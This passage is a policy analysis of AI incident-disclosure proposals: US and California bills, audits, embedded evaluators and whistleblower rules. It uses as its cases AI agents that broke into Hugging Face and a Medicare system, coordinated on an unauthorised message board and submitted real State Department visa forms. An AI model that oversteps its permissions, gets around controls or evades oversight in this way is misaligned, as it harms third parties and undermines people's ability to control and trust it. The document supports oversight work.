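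The FTC can act against misleading statements more easily than against silence. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors. A company that publishes a detailed system card gives the FTC more statements to check than one that publishes almost nothing. If the agency punished honest mistakes in system cards, companies would have a reason to disclose less.

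The most serious case is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of having "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and he blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these claims.

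Before the suit, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can get around technical controls. It promised stricter controls on its agents, more isolated test environments, and more spending on ways to intervene quickly when a model misbehaves. In these statements, OpenAI did not concede that it had misled anyone, and improving safeguards does not prove earlier negligence.

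Bonta is reportedly relying on public nuisance law and a general ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither requires the attack to be a critical safety incident, so the state can act despite SB 53's narrow definition of that term. The accusations concern how OpenAI tested its models more than how long it took to disclose the results. If California wins, the case will establish more about a developer's duty to contain its agents than about its duty to report what they do.

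The suit may still reveal a lot about disclosure. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and his office says the company still hasn't answered detailed questions about other incidents. His office claims that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", but so far this is only a suspicion. In a lawsuit the state can demand internal messages and question staff under oath, which the outside investigators OpenAI invited in August had no power to do.

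## Proposed disclosure frameworks

The main proposals for stricter rules would make AI companies report incidents sooner, and several would cover breakouts that existing laws miss. But most would send the reports to governments, and few would make a developer warn the organisation its model had broken into. Other proposals deal with what system cards contain, who checks them, and what employees can safely reveal.

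### Better evidence in system cards

Suppose a system card reports that a model answered 40% of 50 hard virology questions correctly, and that the company would add safeguards at 50%. A reader can't tell whether that is reassuring. The testers may have made little effort to get the model's best performance, and human specialists may score only 30%. The sample is also small. The 95% margin of error is

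1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.136,

so the model's true score on questions of this kind could be anywhere from 26% to 54%, a range that includes the company's threshold.

STREAM, published by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues in 2025, is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. Under it, a developer explains what the test measures, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how well people do on the same questions, and how the company drew its conclusion from the score. Almost all of this can go in a system card without including dangerous questions or answers, so the fear of helping attackers is a poor reason to leave it out. However, STREAM is voluntary, and it can't reveal a test that a company ran but never mentioned.

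Anthropic proposed a broader framework in July 2025. It would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, and would make it illegal to lie about whether they had followed the framework. California's SB 53 has since put much of this into law, but with a different threshold. Anthropic suggested covering companies with roughly $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending. SB 53 reserves its main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, so a company that spent billions on a powerful model but had no revenue would only have to disclose basic facts about it.

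Partnership on AI emphasises what happens after release, including incidents and violations of the companies' usage rules. A bipartisan bill in the US House, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission set compulsory standards for public reports on training data, algorithms and the data that models collect in use. According to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*, ten House members cited the breakouts when they asked for quick action on this and other bills. The bill is only loosely connected to the breakouts, since a list of a model's training data wouldn't show that the model had hacked a website.

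### Publishing the evidence or trusting an auditor

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, thinks AI companies' claims about keeping AI under control are too vague to verify or disprove. Auditors need better evidence before they can check such claims. Cotra wants outside investigators to work like scientists, testing different explanations of what a model did and publishing as much of the evidence as they can.

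She expects this to help the companies as well. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share safety methods in private, so they learn from one another's public reports, which rarely contain enough detail for others to copy the methods. Published evidence would also let outside scientists help set standards. A loss of control could harm these scientists as much as anyone, but they gain much less from moving fast than the companies' employees do.

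Brundage and colleagues rely more on confidential audits. They argue that transparency alone can't produce well-calibrated trust, because many important details should stay secret and only experts can interpret them. The public would rely on an auditor's conclusion, as investors rely on an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts.

Accountants have detailed rules about what counts as revenue or debt, but nobody has equivalent rules for deciding whether a model is under control. Two honest auditors could study the same records and reach different conclusions, which weakens the comparison with accounting. For now, this favours Cotra's approach, because readers can see an investigator's reasoning and argue with it. A company could still need a confidential audit for evidence it can't publish.

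Some of that evidence is dangerous to publish. Full transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, for example, might show criminals how to repeat it. The usual answer is tiered release, in which auditors or regulators get the full version and the public gets a redacted one. This works better if the company marks each redaction and gives the reason, so that an official with the full text can check whether the passage was a security risk or merely embarrassing. The proposed *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the US Commerce Department set standards for these justifications.

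### Faster reports to governments

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is the federal bill aimed most directly at misbehaving models. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. A developer would have seven days to report to the Commerce Department once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that a covered model has done something on a list. The list includes trying to evade oversight, resist shutdown or get into systems without permission, whether or not anyone gets hurt. It also includes some dangerous capabilities, and near misses that the developer's own safeguards did nothing to prevent.

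The bill exempts behaviour that a model shows only because a test was designed to provoke it, as long as the model isn't in public use and the behaviour doesn't suggest that it would act similarly in public use. Without this exemption, companies would have to report every test that succeeded in provoking such behaviour. The exemption probably wouldn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, because the hacking test the agents were taking wasn't designed to make them attack a real company, though OpenAI might have tried to use it. It would be even harder to apply to the Medicare breach, because that agent was only researching spending on medicines.

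OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so a seven-day deadline would have expired on 19 August. The maximum fine is $2 million, and each further day of a violation counts as a separate offence. If OpenAI had reported on 10 September, the day it told Australia, it would have been 22 days late and could have owed up to $44 million. That is only about 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion a year, but far more than California's $1 million maximum for a single violation.

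In return, the bill offers developers generous protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence in court against the company that filed it, and no government could use it to regulate the company or take enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting law itself. Officials could still use the report to respond to a danger, and prosecutors could rely on evidence they found independently. Pilots who report their mistakes get similar protection, but not for deliberate violations. Moran's bill has no such limit, so even a company that had knowingly ignored a warning could keep its report out of court.

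Moran's House bill would require frontier AI developers to report dangerous activity, but the public couldn't use records laws to obtain the reports. The Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours about any report that involved an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. It would also consult developers when deciding which models to cover. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) quotes Moran as wanting AI to flourish "but not without accountability". LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists him as the bill's only sponsor.

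The more ambitious FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would require safety frameworks, reports on new models, outside audits and incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in an earlier draft. Unlike California's definition of such an incident, the bill's definition would include loss of control even if it didn't cause death or injury.

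That would probably cover the Hugging Face attack, but the bill doesn't define "loss of control". A company could argue that it never lost control of an agent it was able to switch off.

California may go further. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations, released on 18 November, would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If the 48-hour deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to tell the state by 14 August, but whether it would have applied depends on a definition that the legislature hasn't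 written yet.

### Which incidents should count

An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October shows how hard this definition will be to write. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

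A rule that covered only hacking or serious harm would miss this incident, although a model had acted on a government website without anyone telling it to. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training, but Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to report incidents.

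The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a national reporting hub with a very broad scope. It would use the OECD's definitions of an AI incident and an AI hazard, which cover harm that has already happened and situations likely to cause harm.

But a broad definition of an incident could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. If 1% of the 141,000 test runs that Anthropic searched for breakouts had contained some minor attempt to get around a restriction, the company would have had about 1,400 incidents to report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists sorting through incident reports among the choices that will affect how well SB 53 works. One solution would be to require an immediate report whenever a model reaches someone else's system, and regular totals for all other incidents.

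OpenAI has proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That requirement would cover many breakouts, but it might not cover the visa applications or the German wiki, where agents edited pages without needing to steal anything.

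The proposal would still address a delay that reporting deadlines can't, the 54 days OpenAI took to find the Medicare breach. But as Engadget describes it, the proposal has no deadline for reporting what the monitoring finds.

### Warning the victim

Singapore's request for immediate notice of incidents is simpler than any of these definitions. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI replied that governments should set the deadlines and that it would support legislation.

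OpenAI's Chris Lehane compared the rules he has in mind to those for reporting software vulnerabilities. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker privately and allows a fixed time for repairs before publishing. Google's security researchers usually allow 90 days. Telling the affected party first makes sense for breakouts too, because the owner of a hacked website can fix the flaw before criminals hear about it.

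However, the researcher who finds a software flaw usually wants to publish it, and the deadline protects the public from a maker who would rather keep quiet. In a breakout, the developer that finds the flaw also caused the break-in, so it may be as keen as the victim to avoid publicity. OpenAI lets the organisations in its review of old cases decide whether to be named, and publishes only a general account if they decline. A small business may deserve that choice, but a government agency that holds citizens' health data has a weaker claim to it.

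A rule modelled on software vulnerability disclosure would therefore need one deadline of a few days for warning the victim and a later one for telling the public. The second could be extended while the victim fixed the flaw. None of the American proposals described here is known to include both deadlines.

### Stronger audits

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the companies with the most capable models. At the lowest level, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can mainly comment on a particular system. At the second, the auditor would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word, and examine the whole company, including how it uses models in-house. Depending on the audit, that could mean interviewing staff and reading records of safety decisions.

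An audit can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. A serious incident would trigger a new review. To speed up adoption, they suggest that governments require audits of the AI they buy.

The FRONTIER Act would require "large" developers to undergo an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. "Very large" developers would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards are good enough. This assessment partly answers the objection that audits replace safety with paperwork. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company couldn't pass its audit just by promising very little.

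The verifier's test is still hard to apply. Under it, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of thousands of deaths, without an agreed way to estimate either. But the bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict, since they could lose their licence if a model they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. They could keep it if they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, but the developer had failed to act.

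The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a developer counts as "large" only if, over three years, it has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. If each yearly audit cost a hypothetical $1 million, three would add 0.3% to that $1 billion. Small firms often complain that rules like these favour giants, but the stronger objection is that the bill may exempt some big spenders. A company that spent $20 billion on AI but had revenue of only $40 million wouldn't count as large, because it must meet both thresholds.

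California's recommendations combine licensed auditors with standards set by the state. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes independent testing throughout training, development and release. The state could also order a shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which outsiders currently have little way to find out. All of these measures need legislation. SB 813, which Newsom signed earlier in the autumn, sets up independent verifiers from 1 January but makes the scheme voluntary, according to the California State Senate.

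### An industry standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a mostly industry-funded American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. OpenAI said in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

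Industry funding would help the body pay for skilled staff and computing power, which governments struggle to afford. But FINRA's authority also depends on a law that requires most brokers to join and on oversight by a federal regulator. If an AI body lacked similar backing, a developer could leave after a bad result.

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with them and had the lowest score in SaferAI's assessment of safety frameworks, so it has its own reasons to dislike standards they write. His complaint about who writes the rules is still reasonable, because a body run by three companies could choose tests that suit their products or set requirements that only they can afford to meet.

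Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would supervise auditors instead of testing models, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This would help readers judge an audit report from an unfamiliar firm, though it would take years to build up enough auditors to supervise.

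### Who controls what evaluators publish

In September, Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, who would work inside AI companies every day, and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported of both commitments. Such evaluators can notice things that an annual audit would miss. One working at OpenAI in May might have heard about the agents' unauthorised message board two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Newsom's order also asked officials how to require outside safety evaluators at AI companies.

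How useful embedded evaluators are to the public depends on whether they can report what they find. An evaluator under the restrictions OpenAI placed on the Hugging Face investigators might learn of the next Medicare breach within a day but have to keep quiet about it.

Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in an audit report but not influence its conclusions. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, and the public might get a redacted one. California's recommendations are stricter and would require verifiers to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A company could still hide a finding from the public, but regulators would see it and could question the redaction.

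Companies can fairly object that an evaluator free to publish anything might reveal a trade secret or a security flaw, and that they would therefore share less. The threat to share less works only while access is voluntary. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. If the law guaranteed access, an evaluator would have less to lose by publishing unfavorable findings.

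Auditors face similar pressure when the companies they audit pay them. Newsom's advisers suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, so that auditors wouldn't need to please a company to get their next job. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and AI company jobs. Several contributors to their paper work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get more work if audits became common. The same disclosure rules should apply to these contributors, though their financial interest doesn't make the proposal wrong.

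Few people understand frontier models well enough to check them, and many of these people move between companies, governments and research groups. For example, by the time the Carnegie report came out in November, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, an adviser had joined OpenAI, and another writer had joined the California office that receives incident reports. A long mandatory wait between jobs would reduce conflicts of interest but make good auditors harder to find.

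### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees sometimes know about a problem before any auditor does, but SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if their work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. California's advisers propose extending protection to contractors and former employees. Contractors matter because AI companies use outside firms to run tests, as Google, Meta and Anthropic did with Irregular. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect people who report AI dangers to federal authorities or their own managers.

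These changes would protect more people but wouldn't necessarily let them talk to anyone new, such as a journalist. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind went further in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish employees for going public if no adequate process existed, as long as the employees protected trade secrets.

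An employee may see only part of the evidence and raise a false alarm, which is a good reason to offer a confidential channel first. But a channel that leads only to officials does little for the public if the officials keep quiet. A fixed period after which the employee may speak publicly, like the one used for disclosing software flaws, would give the company and the regulator time to respond without letting them suppress the warning.

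### The proposals compared

The table leaves out the proposals that protect whistleblowers instead of requiring a report. A dash means the proposal, as published or described, doesn't settle the point.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who hears | Deadline | Who checks | Sanction | Would it cover a breakout during testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Report of a chemical or biological test | Public | – | Readers | None | No |
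| Anthropic's 2025 framework | New model or framework | Public | At release for models | Mainly the developer | Legal penalty for lying | Not specifically |
| Cotra's evidence transparency | Outside investigation | Public | – | Other scientists | None | Yes, if somebody investigates |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Listed behaviour, capabilities and near misses | Commerce Department | 7 days | Department can inspect records | Up to $2 million, each day counted separately | Probably |
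| FRONTIER Act | Critical safety incident | Commerce Department, and states that opt in | 72 hours | Auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Probably, as loss of control |
| California's recommendations | Wider range of incidents | State | 48 hours if critical | Licensed verifiers | – | That is the aim |
| OpenAI's SB 53 amendments | Conduct that could breach a third party's security and data | – | – | Developer's own monitoring | – | Often |
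| Singapore's request | Any incident | Governments | Immediately | – | None | Yes |
| Brundage and colleagues' audits | Regular audit, change or serious incident | Company's board, some regulators, public in part | – | Accredited auditor | Auditor can lose accreditation | Yes, afterwards |
| Embedded evaluators | Continuous presence | Depends on the terms | – | The evaluator | – | Yes, if free to report it |
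| Industry standards body | Model ready for release | – | Before release | The body | – | – |

### Who supports them and who could block them

Support for disclosure has grown, at least in public. OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025 and said they preferred national rules, while Anthropic supported it, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI now wants California to strengthen the law. Anthropic called the state's latest recommendations encouraging but did not endorse each one. California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

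Representative Sam Liccardo said disclosure, transparency and third-party audits already had support from both large developers and safety campaigners, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. However, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry opposition to the audits and data-sharing in an earlier draft of the House legislation. Senators have discussed a stronger approach, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. President Trump has said existing powers are adequate, which suggests he wouldn't sign new rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

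A federal law could also override state proposals. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, a clause its sponsors aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would benefit from a single set of rules, and people in the other 47 states would get protections they now lack. But if California adopted a 48-hour deadline and Congress then passed the bill, the 72-hour federal deadline would probably replace it. California's attorney general could still opt in to receive the reports and help enforce the federal law, but the state could no longer tighten its own reporting rules after another breakout.
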